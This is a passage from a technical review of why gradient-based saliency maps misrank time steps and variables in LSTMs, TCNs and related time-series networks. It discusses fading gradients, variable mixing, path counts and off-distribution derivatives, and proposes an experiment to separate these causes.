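Only the product in the middle gets longer as $t$ moves back in time. To find one of its factors, Ismail and colleagues differentiate the LSTM's equations. Written as if every quantity were a single number, the result is

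$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}=\tanh(c_t)\,W_o\,o_t(1-o_t)+o_t\big(1-\tanh^2 c_t\big)\Big[c_{t-1}W_a\,a_t(1-a_t)+\tilde c_t\,W_b\,b_t(1-b_t)+b_t\,W_c\,(1-\tilde c_t^{\,2})+a_t\Big]$$

Here $a_t$, $b_t$ and $o_t$ are the gates defined earlier, known as the forget, input and output gates. The weights $W$ connect the previous hidden state to the three gates and to the new content $\tilde c_t$. Ismail and colleagues argue that the terms containing a weight die out over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. What remains is

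$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\approx o_t\,\big(1-\tanh^2 c_t\big)\,a_t$$

None of these three numbers can exceed 1, so the product shrinks with every step.

This formula probably exaggerates the fading. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, split the LSTM's gradient into a route through the memory $c_t$ and other routes through the hidden state. Along the memory, each step multiplies the derivative by the forget gate alone. The output gate and the slope of the tanh come in only once, at the end:

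$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t}\approx o_T\,\big(1-\tanh^2 c_T\big)\prod_{i=t+1}^{T}a_i$$

With an output gate of 0.5, a tanh slope of 0.8 and a forget gate of 0.95, the 2019 formula gives a factor of 0.38 per step, which leaves about $2\times10^{-10}$ of the gradient after 23 steps. The gradient also fades along the memory route whenever the forget gates stay below 1, but much more slowly, with 31 percent left after 23 steps.

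In real networks, gradients can fade at quite different rates. Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, measured how strongly the final hidden state of a one-layer LSTM responds to each earlier input. Before training, an LSTM with the usual starting values lost about 17 percent of this sensitivity per step, a factor of 0.83. With chrono initialisation, which sets the initial gates so that memory lasts about as long as the task requires, the factor was 0.96. The table applies these two rates, and an illustrative 0.9, to the series lengths in this comparison.

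| Factor per step | After 23 steps (24-hour record) | After 49 steps | After 99 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |
| 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The measured rates are approximate because Kholodniak and Prokhorov fitted them to the more recent half of each sequence, and because the decay under chrono initialisation was not really exponential. After 100 training updates on sequences of 200 and 400 steps, the usual LSTM's factor was about 0.88, close to the round number.

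If each step back in time multiplies the gradient by 0.9, an entry in the first of 24 hours needs about 11 times the local effect of an entry in the last hour to get the same saliency. In a series of 100 steps, it needs about 34,000 times the effect. The shorter intensive-care record could therefore have limited the damage from fading gradients, but this is an inference, because Meng and colleagues did not measure gradients hour by hour.

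A gradient that fades slowly doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In one of Kholodniak and Prokhorov's tasks, the network has to add two marked numbers and ignore the rest. After 100 updates, the LSTM with chrono initialisation responded as strongly to unmarked numbers as to marked ones. Its gradient reached the early steps before the network had learned which of them to use.

### Early, middle and late boxes

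The artificial datasets from 2019 were a precursor to the benchmark with known informative features, and they use the same kind of shifted box as the class signal. Each example has 100 variables and 100 time steps of Gaussian noise. The box covers roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. In three other datasets, the box changes position between examples, or three smaller boxes cover different variables at different times.

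Ismail and colleagues tested only saliency, as the simplest representative of the gradient-based methods. Their main measure is the weighted Jaccard similarity between the saliency map $R$ and the absolute values of the input:

$$J=\frac{\sum_i\min(|x_i|,R_i)}{\sum_i\max(|x_i|,R_i)}$$

The table gives this similarity, with the network's percentage accuracy in brackets. Self-attention here means the classifier takes a weighted combination of the hidden states from all time steps.

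| Position of the signal | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM with self-attention | LSTM with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early box | 0.000 (53.4) | 0.000 (50.7) | 0.048 (100) | 0.103 (100) |
| Middle box | 0.000 (98.6) | 0.000 (53.2) | 0.048 (100) | 0.124 (100) |
| Late box | 0.019 (100) | 0.013 (100) | 0.045 (100) | 0.110 (100) |
| Position varies | 0.000 (49.1) | 0.000 (51.5) | 0.060 (100) | 0.104 (77.6) |
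| Three early boxes | 0.000 (52.2) | 0.000 (51.3) | 0.025 (100) | 0.108 (100) |
| Three middle boxes | 0.000 (51.8) | 0.000 (51.3) | 0.075 (99.9) | 0.106 (100) |

On four of the six datasets, the plain LSTM was right about half the time, which is no better than chance. It had found no signal, so a saliency map that shows none may be faithful to the model. These four zeros reflect failed training and are not evidence about saliency. The same is true of five of the six results for the bidirectional LSTM.

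With the middle box, the LSTM classified 98.6 percent of the examples correctly, so it must have used the box. Its similarity was still 0.000.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the box covers 40 variables, and at every step the memory multiplies its previous value by 0.92 and adds the sum of those variables. With the box in steps 31 to 70, the final memory averages +39.5 or −39.5, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 16.1, so its sign matches the class 99 percent of the time. But the gradient for each step is 0.92 to the power of its distance from the end, so all 30 noise steps after the box rank above every step inside it. The box gets 8 percent of the saliency although it covers 40 percent of the time steps.

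The same model is right 53 percent of the time on the early box and almost always on the late one, much like the real LSTM. The match is partly luck, because I chose the box size and the factor for illustration.

 

In this model, a small change in the last step moves the output 12 times as much as the same change in step 70. The map reflects this sensitivity correctly but doesn't show where the signal is.

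### How much the similarity scores can show

Weighted Jaccard similarity is a poor measure of a ranking. If the box covers 40 variables and 40 steps, a perfect map, with 1 on every informative entry and 0 elsewhere, scores about 0.14, because the noise outside the box adds to the denominator. A map with 1 everywhere scores about 0.54. Dividing a good map by 1,000 would bring its similarity close to zero without changing the order of its entries. The LSTM's 0.000 on the middle box shows that its gradients were tiny, but tiny gradients can still rank the entries well.

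The second measure, a normalized distance from the perfect map, is more informative. An all-zero map has a distance of 1, and as long as no score exceeds 1, the distance falls below 1 only if more saliency lies inside the box than outside. The plain LSTM's distance was 1.003 for the middle box and 0.985 for the late one. With input-cell attention, the distances on the three single-box datasets ranged from 0.891 to 0.914, so most of the saliency lay inside the box wherever the box was.

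A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, objected to both measures. The reviewer saw no clear reason to compare a saliency map with the input, and noted that the distance penalizes scores above 1 even though such scores mark an entry as important.

In 2021, Ismail and colleagues provided better evidence by repeating the test with early, intermediate and late boxes and measuring precision and recall. Both rose for an ordinary LSTM as the box moved later. Precision depends on how the saliency is distributed, not on its overall size, so the bias toward late steps is not just an artifact of the earlier measures.

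Fading gradients can't explain every low score from 2019, however. Ismail and colleagues also tested LSTMs with max pooling, which passes the largest value of each hidden unit over time to the classifier. These networks were at least 99.9 percent accurate on all six datasets, yet their similarities were 0.001 to 0.003. Max pooling gives early steps a short route to the output, but the gradient for each hidden unit flows back from just one time step, which may leave most of a box with no gradient.

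### Why some LSTMs learned nothing

The gradient that produces a saliency map travels back through the same steps as the gradient that trains the network. If the training gradient fades too much, the network cannot learn from early inputs. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, point out that although a forget gate near 1 would preserve the gradient, the network has to learn that value from a gradient that has already faded.

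In one experiment, small LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler kind of gated network, had to compare two symbols at opposite ends of a sequence. On long sequences, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing between the two remaining labels. Moving both symbols into the last ten positions in 20 percent of the training examples kept average accuracy at about 90 percent or more, even though every test example still had its symbols at the two ends.

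In a two-class version with 100 steps, they recorded the largest gradient that reached each position during training. In a GRU that failed to learn the task, this gradient shrank by about nine orders of magnitude from the end of the sequence to the beginning. In a GRU of the same design that also trained on short-range examples and learned the task, it stayed within about one order of magnitude. The rate of fading therefore depends heavily on the training data as well as the architecture.

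This could also help the LSTM in intensive care, where data from the last few hours alone predict a patient's risk fairly well and may be easy for the gates to learn from. But one result in the 2019 data fits this explanation badly. When the position of the box varied, it should have been near the end in some examples, yet the plain LSTM still reached only 49.1 percent.

### Input-cell attention

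Input-cell attention gives the gradient a shorter path. At each step $s$, the LSTM normally receives only the current input. Ismail and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of all inputs so far:

$$A_s=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_s^{\top})\big),\qquad m_s=\frac1r\sum_{k=1}^{r}\big(A_sX_s\big)_k$$

The matrix $X_s$ has one row for each time step up to $s$. Each of the $r$ rows of $A_s$ contains weights that add up to 1 and gives a weighted sum of the inputs in $X_s$. The LSTM receives $m_s$, the average of these $r$ sums. At the last step, $m_T$ includes every input directly, so the gradient can travel from the output to step 1 through a single LSTM update. If the attention weights are all equal in a series of 100 steps, this path multiplies the gradient for each input by 0.01, whether the input is early or late. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the ordinary path multiplies the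 gradient for the first input by about 0.00003.

The direct path gives all variables at a time step the same attention weight. As a side effect, it ranks the variables in the same order at every step, leaving aside changes in the weights themselves. That suits a single rectangular box very well. But the similarities were about as high for three separate boxes, so the shape of the test data is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

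The reviewer who had criticized the measures also rejected the claim in the paper's title, that the method reduces vanishing saliency in recurrent networks. Because the LSTM is unchanged and its gradient still fades, the reviewer attributed the improvement to attention in the last few steps. The reviewer also thought the method ignored most of the temporal order. In response, Ismail and colleagues applied input-cell attention to only the last 10 steps on the middle-box data. Saliency reached further back than in the plain LSTM but eventually vanished. They concluded that the network needs attention at every step.

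The reviewer was not convinced, and suggested that the sudden switch from raw to averaged inputs might have disrupted the LSTM. If the last ten cells could attend to the whole series, every input also had a short path to the output, so recurrence alone can't explain why the saliency still vanished. The published result is a saliency map of only one example.

Two reviewers proposed a more direct test, using attention without an LSTM. If that worked equally well, these tasks would not need the recurrent part. In the meta-review, the NeurIPS area chair acknowledged some confusion about the experiments but judged that the response had resolved most of the harshest reviewer's points.

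Adding attention did not always help. In an LSTM that already had self-attention, adding input-cell attention lowered the similarity on four of the six datasets. It raised the similarity from 0.048 to 0.124 on the early box but lowered it from 0.048 to 0.014 on the middle one. A shorter path allows early entries to receive a large gradient, but whether they do depends on the trained network.

### Brain scans with a resting period at the end

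The brain-imaging experiment gives stronger evidence against the LSTM's saliency maps because some of its time steps are known to be uninformative. Ismail and colleagues used Human Connectome Project scans, with activity in 360 brain regions at each time step, and trained networks to tell whether a person was playing a gambling game or doing a memory task. Each example had 38 steps of the task followed by 10 steps of rest. Networks trained on the resting steps alone did no better than chance, so those steps held no usable information about the task.

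More than 70 percent of the LSTM's top entries (the top 10 percent by saliency) nevertheless came from the resting period. A random ranking would have put about 21 percent there, because the resting period makes up 21 percent of the time steps.

Removing these top entries lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent. For the LSTM with input-cell attention, removing its own top 10 percent lowered accuracy by 9.5 percent. One network may be more fragile than the other, but the plain LSTM itself lost more accuracy, 6 percent, when Ismail and colleagues removed the entries that the attention network had ranked highest. The plain LSTM therefore depended more on entries chosen with another network's gradients than on those chosen with its own.

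### The same pattern without recurrence

Attribution scores can also concentrate at the latest time step in a network without recurrent memory. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian used an attention network to predict circulatory failure every five minutes over a week in intensive care. The gradient and SHAP-based maps were almost empty for earlier steps and changed markedly from one five-minute step to the next.

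Attention links the current prediction directly to earlier steps, so an LSTM's fading memory cannot be the cause. One possible reason is that the current measurements did matter most, since both patients whose maps Yadav and Subbian examined were already in circulatory failure at the chosen moments. There were only two patients and no test of what the network used, so the maps cannot show whether the earlier hours were unimportant or the methods missed them.

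## TCNs: maps that find the time step but not the variable

The intensive-care TCN has no recurrent memory, so fading through one cannot explain the poor feature rankings. Another possible cause is the weakness Ismail and colleagues found in their 2020 benchmark, where attribution methods identified the right time steps but not the right variables. In two experiments, they gave networks the same data arranged in different shapes to find out when this happens.

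### One dataset in several shapes

In the first experiment, Ismail and colleagues trained a TCN and an ordinary image CNN on the middle-box data. The CNN treated the whole table as a picture, and its maps showed the box. The TCN's maps showed the right time steps but did not separate the variables within them.

The entries were also grouped by whether their time step and their variable were informative. An entry directly above the box, for example, has an informative time step but an uninformative variable. The CNN's gradients were larger for entries where both were informative than for the other groups. The TCN's gradients did not show this pattern and depended mainly on the time step.

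The data may have favoured the CNN, because the informative variables are adjacent. Shuffling the variables would make no difference to a TCN, which has a separate weight for each one, but it would break up the rectangle of informative values in the CNN's input. The variables in hospital records have no natural order. Ismail and colleagues warn against treating time series as images, since this often lowers accuracy and increases the dimensionality.

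In the second experiment, they reshaped MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels and gave them to a TCN in three forms:

| Variables | Time steps | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | Clear |
| 2 | 392 | Hard to read |
| 28 | 28 | Hard to read |

The clear map in the first row is weak evidence that the method can find the right variable, because with only one variable, finding the right time step is the same as finding the right pixel. The reshaping also changes the length of the series. A TCN with filters of size 3, doubling dilations and one convolution per layer needs four layers to cover 28 steps and nine to cover 784.

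The result with two variables is more informative because adding just one variable was enough to spoil the map. If one variable holds the first 392 pixels and the other holds the rest, each pixel in the top half of the digit shares a time step with the pixel 14 rows below it. A method that highlights whole time steps would then show a copy of each half on top of the other. Ismail and colleagues judged these maps by eye and gave no scores, so it is unclear how much worse the second variable made them.

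They concluded that saliency breaks down when a network's input combines time and variables, and called the exact mathematical mechanism an open question.

### A candidate mechanism in the first layer

The following explanation is an original derivation, not a published result. It starts from the first convolution of a TCN, which has a dilation of 1. Filter $j$ computes

$$z_j(s)=b_j+\sum_i\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}w_{j,i,m}\,x_{i,s-m}$$

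where $x_{i,s-m}$ is the value of variable $i$ at $m$ steps before $s$, and $w_{j,i,m}$ is the filter's weight for it. If $\delta_j(s)=\partial f/\partial z_j(s)$ is the gradient that arrives at this hidden unit from the output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,t}}=\sum_j\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}w_{j,i,m}\,\delta_j(t+m)$$

The hidden gradients $\delta_j$ have no index for the variable, so at a given time step all variables receive the same hidden gradients, and only the filter weights distinguish one variable from another. Doubling the hidden gradients doubles the derivatives for all variables, and setting them to zero makes all those derivatives zero.

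The skip connection around the first block also mixes the variables, because Bai and colleagues insert a convolution of size 1 there whenever a block's input and output have different widths.

A small example has three variables and two filters of size 1. Only variable 1 carries the class signal. Filter A weights the three variables by 1.0, 0.6 and −0.8, and filter B weights them by 0.8, −0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the saliency for four time steps with different hidden gradients.

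| Time step | $\delta_A$ | $\delta_B$ | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three variables get much higher scores at step 2 than at step 1. Variable 3 carries no signal, but at step 2 it scores nearly three times as high as variable 1 does at step 1. Both uninformative variables score even higher at step 3, because filter B is inactive there and its weights no longer partly cancel those of filter A, as they did at step 2.

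Shared hidden gradients would not ruin the ranking if the filters' weights on uninformative variables were near zero, but training starts from random weights and may not remove the ones on these variables. In the large middle box, a handful of the 900 informative entries is enough to classify almost every example, so small weights on the noise hardly affect accuracy. The remaining weights appear in the map wherever the hidden gradients are large.

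How much damage they do depends on their size. Suppose the gradient for an uninformative variable is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gradient for an informative variable has the same spread around a learned value $\mu$. The informative variable has the larger absolute gradient with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)^2+\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right]^2$$

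where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 64 percent for $\mu=\sigma$, 86 percent for $\mu=2\sigma$ and 97 percent for $\mu=3\sigma$, while chance is 50 percent. Having more active filters helps, because learned weights that point the same way add up while random ones partly cancel.

This mechanism is only a tendency. With 50 variables, as few as 17 filters of size 3 provide 51 weight vectors. If 50 of these are linearly independent, any pattern of scores over the variables can arise from some set of hidden gradients.

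A map that reflects leftover weights may be faithful to the network and still locate the signal poorly. It would also do badly in ROAR, because the retrained network starts from new random weights and loses no accuracy when the masked entries carried no information.

An image CNN avoids most of this. Its filters cover a small patch, so each hidden unit has a position among the variables as well as in time:

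$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,t}}=\sum_j\sum_{a,b}w_{j,a,b}\,\delta_j(i-a,\,t-b)$$

With 3-by-3 filters, two variables three or more rows apart share no hidden gradients in the first layer. The filter weights are also the same for every variable. Deeper layers combine more distant rows, but the gradient can still be large at one row and small at another in the same time step.

### Class activation maps, where mixing removes the variables completely

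Another kind of explanation for convolutional networks shows the same problem in a purer form. A class activation map (CAM) needs a network that averages its last convolutional layer over time before classifying. If $A_m(t)$ is the output of that layer's filter $m$ and $w_m$ is its weight for the predicted class, the map is

$$\text{CAM}(t)=\sum_m w_m\,A_m(t)$$

A class activation map has one score per time step and none per variable. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the first convolution, which mixes all variables.

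The obvious remedy is a network whose filters slide over each variable separately. Its map has a row for every variable, but the filters cannot detect a pattern that depends on two variables at once. Boniol and colleagues therefore proposed a network that can compare variables and still yield a separate score for each:

1. Arrange the $D$ variables in $D$ rows, each of which contains all the variables in a different cyclic order. The filters read whole rows, so they can compare variables.
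2. Compute the class activation map, which now has one score for every row and time step.
3. Repeat this for many random orders of the variables (100 in the main experiments) without retraining, and record the average activation for each variable in each position.
4. Score a variable at a time step by how much the activation varies with the variable's position, multiplied by the average activation at that step.

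They tested the method by inserting short patterns into two randomly chosen variables. In the simpler task, only one class contains the patterns. In the harder task, both classes contain them, and the class depends on whether the two patterns occur at the same time. The table gives results for 10 variables and three versions of ResNet. The map score is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the patterns.

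| | Ordinary ResNet, CAM | Separate variables, CAM | Rearranged variables, dCAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler task: accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Simpler task: map score | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Harder task: accuracy | 0.82 | 0.54 | 1.00 | |
| Harder task: map score | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

On the simpler task, all three networks classify perfectly, so accuracy does not explain the differences between their maps. If the two patterns do not overlap, only 1 of the 10 variables is informative at any relevant time step, so a map with perfect timing and no information about variables would score 0.10. The ordinary ResNet's map scores 0.09, so it finds the time steps almost perfectly but can't distinguish the variables at all.

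A network that keeps the variables separate is barely better than guessing on the harder task. Over 23 real datasets, separating the variables lowered average accuracy from 0.766 to 0.747 for ResNet and from 0.758 to 0.701 for a plain CNN. The rearranged ResNet reached 0.793. But with 100 variables, none of the rearranged networks exceeded 60 percent accuracy on the harder task, so dCAM may not suit a record with 164 variables.

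These results support only part of the explanation for the TCN. A class activation map cannot distinguish between variables because it never passes back through the first layer, but a gradient passes back through that layer's weights and can recover some information about the variables.

### Mixing is not specific to the TCN

The derivation applies to the LSTM and the Transformer with hardly any change. An LSTM computes its three gates and its new content from weighted sums of all variables at a time step. With $r$ running over all these sums, the gradient is

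$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,t}}=\sum_r u_{r,i}\,\delta_r(t)$$

and again the hidden gradients are the same for every variable. The Transformer's input layer, which turns the variables of each time step into one vector, leads to the same formula. Yet in the intensive-care study by Meng and colleagues, the gradient-based methods clearly beat the random ranking on both of these networks. Mixing therefore cannot explain by itself why the TCN did worst.

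In *CAFO*, Kim and Hahn (2024) write that most explanation methods for multivariate time series share this weakness and are better at finding important periods than key variables. Their alternative for convolutional networks uses an attention module to score whole variables.

Methods that don't use gradients can also highlight whole time steps. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) includes maps for a mortality task on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the intensive-care database. The maps show this tendency for FIT, which scores observations by how much they shift the predicted probabilities. The gradient-based methods it compared tended to favour later observations. But in real patients many variables can become important at the same moment, so a map that highlights a whole hour is not necessarily wrong.

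### The IMV-LSTM as a test

The IMV-LSTM, which keeps its variables apart, had by far the largest gap over the random ranking in intensive care. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, designed it to prevent an LSTM from blending all variables into one hidden state. The new content for the hidden state $h_t^n$ of variable $n$ depends only on that variable's own past and present:

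$$\tilde c_t^{\,n}=\tanh\big(W^n h_{t-1}^n+U^n x_t^n+b^n\big)$$

Guo and colleagues built two versions, IMV-Tensor and IMV-Full. In IMV-Tensor, the gates are separate as well, so the network amounts to parallel LSTMs, one per variable, whose results are combined only in a final attention stage. Each variable then has its own hidden gradients, so one variable can have a large gradient while another at the same hour has almost none. In IMV-Full, the gates still read all variables, so part of the gradient flows through shared units. Meng and colleagues' description of their network fits both versions.

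The mixing explanation predicts the large gap, but the IMV-LSTM differs from the LSTM in other ways that could also produce it. Its attention stage connects every hour of every variable directly to the prediction, which should reduce fading. It was also the most accurate network, so its performance could drop by more.

IMV-Tensor can also be much smaller than a standard LSTM. With 164 variables and four hidden units per variable, its recurrent layer has 15,744 parameters, while a standard LSTM layer of the same width has about 2.15 million. Comparing IMV-Tensor with IMV-Full would be fairer, because both have the same attention stage and differ only in how they compute the gates and update the memory, although they would still have different numbers of parameters.

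### Unequal numbers of paths

Unlike the other architectures, the TCN has more paths to the output from some time steps than from others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in a stack of convolutions with equal weights, the gradient for an input is proportional to its number of paths to the output. With random weights, the average squared gradient is proportional to that number.

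Without dilation, a network with filters of size 2 and $n$ layers has $\binom nt$ paths to the output from an input $t$ steps back. Covering 24 hours takes 23 layers, which gives the two middle hours 1,352,078 paths each and the first and last hours one each.

Dilation makes the numbers more equal but also irregular. With filters of size 3 and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the number of paths from an entry $\tau$ hours before the end is the number of ways to write

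$$\tau=a_1+2a_2+4a_3+8a_4,\qquad a_l\in\{0,1,2\}$$

There is only one way to get $\tau=15$, which is $1+2+4+8$, but there are four ways to get $\tau=16$. The table shows some of the results for a network that predicts from its last time step. The table's last row also includes the second convolution in each block and the skip connections, with random weights that preserve the size of the gradient on average.

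| Hours before the end | 0 | 1 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, one convolution per dilation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Typical gradient, one convolution per dilation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Typical gradient, two convolutions and skip connections | 1 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Both designs favour some hours over their neighbours before training. Skip connections also favour the last hour, because a path that skips all the convolutions stays at that hour.

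Image networks show similar patterns. The appendix of *Dilated convolution with learnable spacings* (2021) compares gradient maps from versions of one pretrained network. The version with a standard dilation of 2 responds to a larger area, but its map has visible gridding artifacts. That network's dilation is fixed, though, while a TCN's doubles from layer to layer. *Scaling up deep neural networks* (2019) calculates that with exponentially growing dilations, the area with meaningful influence grows almost as fast as the full receptive field. So an uneven pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the network ignores distant inputs.

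Training also changes the pattern. Luo and colleagues found that the effective part of an image segmentation network's 505-pixel-wide receptive field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels in diameter during training. The numbers in the table describe a TCN at the start of training and may not hold for a trained one.

Path counts can't explain why maps confuse variables, because they are the same for every variable at a time step. But they could explain a poor result in the removal test on hospital data, where neighbouring hours often hold identical values. If a ranking places the entry 16 hours before the end above the one at 15 hours, masking the first leaves a copy in the second that the retrained network can use. With an LSTM whose scores fade smoothly, several neighbouring hours would be masked together, which would remove more information. Nobody has tested this on a TCN.

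### Weight sharing and ReLU switching

Like mixing, weight sharing doesn't explain why the maps fail on the TCN in particular, because the LSTM and the Transformer also share their input weights over time. A TCN applies the same filters at every time step, so a variable that matters only in the first few hours still has weights in all later hours. It can get high scores there whenever the hidden gradients are large.

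ReLU switching is a better candidate. Because a ReLU blocks the gradient whenever its input is negative, a tiny change in the data can switch a path on or off. This happened to filter B at step 3 in the worked example. An LSTM's gates change smoothly instead.

In a TCN with four blocks, a path through every convolution passes through nine ReLUs that can close it, eight inside the blocks and one at the end of the first block. The final ReLUs of the later blocks have no effect because their input is the sum of two numbers that are never negative. If each of the nine were open half the time, independently of the others, only 1 in 512 such paths would be open for a given input. Which paths are open could vary greatly between patients, a problem related to shattered gradients.

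The ablation results are indirect evidence for a nonlinear cause. In a linear network, ablation and integrated gradients with the same reference input both score an entry as its weight multiplied by its change in value. Mixing, path counts and weight sharing can all occur in a linear network, where they would harm both methods equally. But on the intensive-care TCN, ablation did far better than integrated gradients, and the linear explanations alone cannot account for this difference.

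But ablation also beat integrated gradients on the other three networks. Ablation's AUPRC area was higher by 0.148 on the LSTM, 0.163 on the Transformer and 0.057 on the IMV-LSTM, compared with 0.114 on the TCN. The cause of its advantage is therefore not specific to the TCN. Transformers usually contain ReLUs or similar functions too, which makes switching less likely to be the whole explanation.

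### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies changed one property of a TCN at a time and measured the effect on its attributions. Ismail and colleagues' CNN and TCN differ in filter shape, in weight sharing across variables and in the direction of time, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of mixing. The IMV-LSTM has the problems described above, and the work on path counts measured gradients in image networks without testing any ranking.

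A better experiment would start from one TCN without skip connections and vary four properties independently:

| Possible cause | Ordinary version | Changed version | Expected effect if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing of variables | Filters that read all variables | Separate filters for each variable, combined only before the output | Better ranking of variables within a time step |
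| Unequal paths | Dilations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Dilations 1, 3, 9, 27 | Better ranking of time steps, little change within them |
| ReLU switching | ReLU | A smooth function with a similar shape | Better ranking of both |
| Weight sharing over time | The same first-layer filters at every step | Different first-layer filters at each step | Better ranking where the informative variables change over time |

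With filters of size 3 and one convolution per dilation, the tripled dilations give every time step exactly one path to the last output, because each number has only one representation in base 3. Both versions cover 50 time steps. The tripled version has one fewer layer, but an extra convolution of size 1 would make the depths equal without adding paths.

The four properties can be combined into 16 networks. Training each ten times would take 160 runs per dataset, which is feasible for data of this size. *TS Interpretability Benchmark*, the public code of Ismail and colleagues, already contains the synthetic datasets, the TCN and the attribution methods. Testing weight sharing would require one new dataset, in which the informative variables differ between early and late time steps.

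The main measure should be the probability that an informative variable ranks above an uninformative one at the same informative time step. A random ranking would score 50 percent, and finding the right step would not raise a method's score. A second measure would be the probability that an informative time step ranks above an uninformative one. The networks should have similar accuracy, and the experimenters should replace single variables with fresh noise to check which ones each network uses.

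Starting the first layer's weights close to zero would test the leftover-weight explanation most directly. If uninformative variables score highly because of their initial weights, this should improve the ranking within time steps, even with the same architecture. Repeating the test on an LSTM would show whether mixing does more harm in a TCN than in an LSTM, which must be true if mixing helps explain the intensive-care result.

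## Why an exact gradient can still rank features badly

Fading gradients and the mixing of variables both depend on how a network processes a time series. Other problems can arise on any kind of data and make the derivative's size a poor guide to which features matter, even though backpropagation computes the derivative correctly. Such a problem could explain the intensive-care result only if it did more harm in the TCN than in the other three networks.

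### Changes that never occur in the data

A partial derivative measures how the output changes when one input entry changes and all the others stay fixed. If two entries always move together, neither changes alone in real data, so training doesn't constrain how the network responds when one does.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) works through a minimal case, a series of two time steps in which the second value is always the same multiple of the first, $x_2=\delta x_1$. It compares two models:

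$$f_A=\beta x_2,\qquad f_B=\beta x_2+\gamma\,(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

The bracket is zero for every real series, so the two models make the same predictions on real data. But the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 for $f_A$ and $-\gamma\delta$ for $f_B$. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=\delta=\tfrac12$, both models output 1 for the series $(2,1)$, but their gradients are $(0,\,1)$ and $(-0.25,\,1.5)$. In the paper's experiment, every gradient-based method gave $x_1$ a score of 0 under $f_A$. Under $f_B$, the score was 0.25 for saliency and SmoothGrad and 0.20 for integrated gradients.

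The order of the two steps can also change. With $\gamma=-1$, the second model reduces to $f_B=\tfrac12x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$ but still makes the same predictions.

The paper treats 0 as the correct score for $x_1$ under both models, because $x_1$ adds nothing once $x_2$ is known. That rule seems too strict, because in this example $x_2$ also adds nothing once $x_1$ is known, so both inputs would score 0 even though the prediction depends on the series. The gradient is correct for each formula, but it partly reflects how the output would respond to series that cannot exist.

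Intensive-care records contain many such impossible changes. Each patient's 42 constant variables are repeated to fill 1,008 of the 3,936 entries. In principle, a network could give age a large positive weight in one hour and an equally large negative weight in the next without changing any prediction. All four networks were trained on the same records, but their designs and starting weights affect how they respond to changes that never occur in the data. The TCN could therefore respond more erratically than the others, though the studies covered here do not measure this.

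However, off-distribution changes do not always produce a bad ranking. Ablation also changes one entry while the others stay fixed, and it beat the random ranking by a wide margin on the TCN. Methods that avoid such changes can also miss real effects. FIT, which fills in a removed value from the remaining ones, correctly gave $x_1$ a zero under $f_B$, but it also gave $x_1$ a zero in a third model, where $x_1$ had an effect of its own.

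### Same predictions, different gradients

Gradients can also change when the predictions stay the same on every possible input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the softmax, which turns a classifier's outputs $f_i$ into probabilities. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all outputs leaves the probabilities as they were:

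$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

However, the gradient of each output changes by the gradient of $g$, which can have any pattern. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on VGG19, a pretrained image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the outputs before the softmax became strongly distorted, while those computed after it did not change.

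Using the gradient of the loss removes this freedom, but a small, fast ripple in the loss can still cause a similar problem. Adding $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\varepsilon$ but changes its derivative by up to $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the derivative can change by 10 while the loss changes by at most 0.001.

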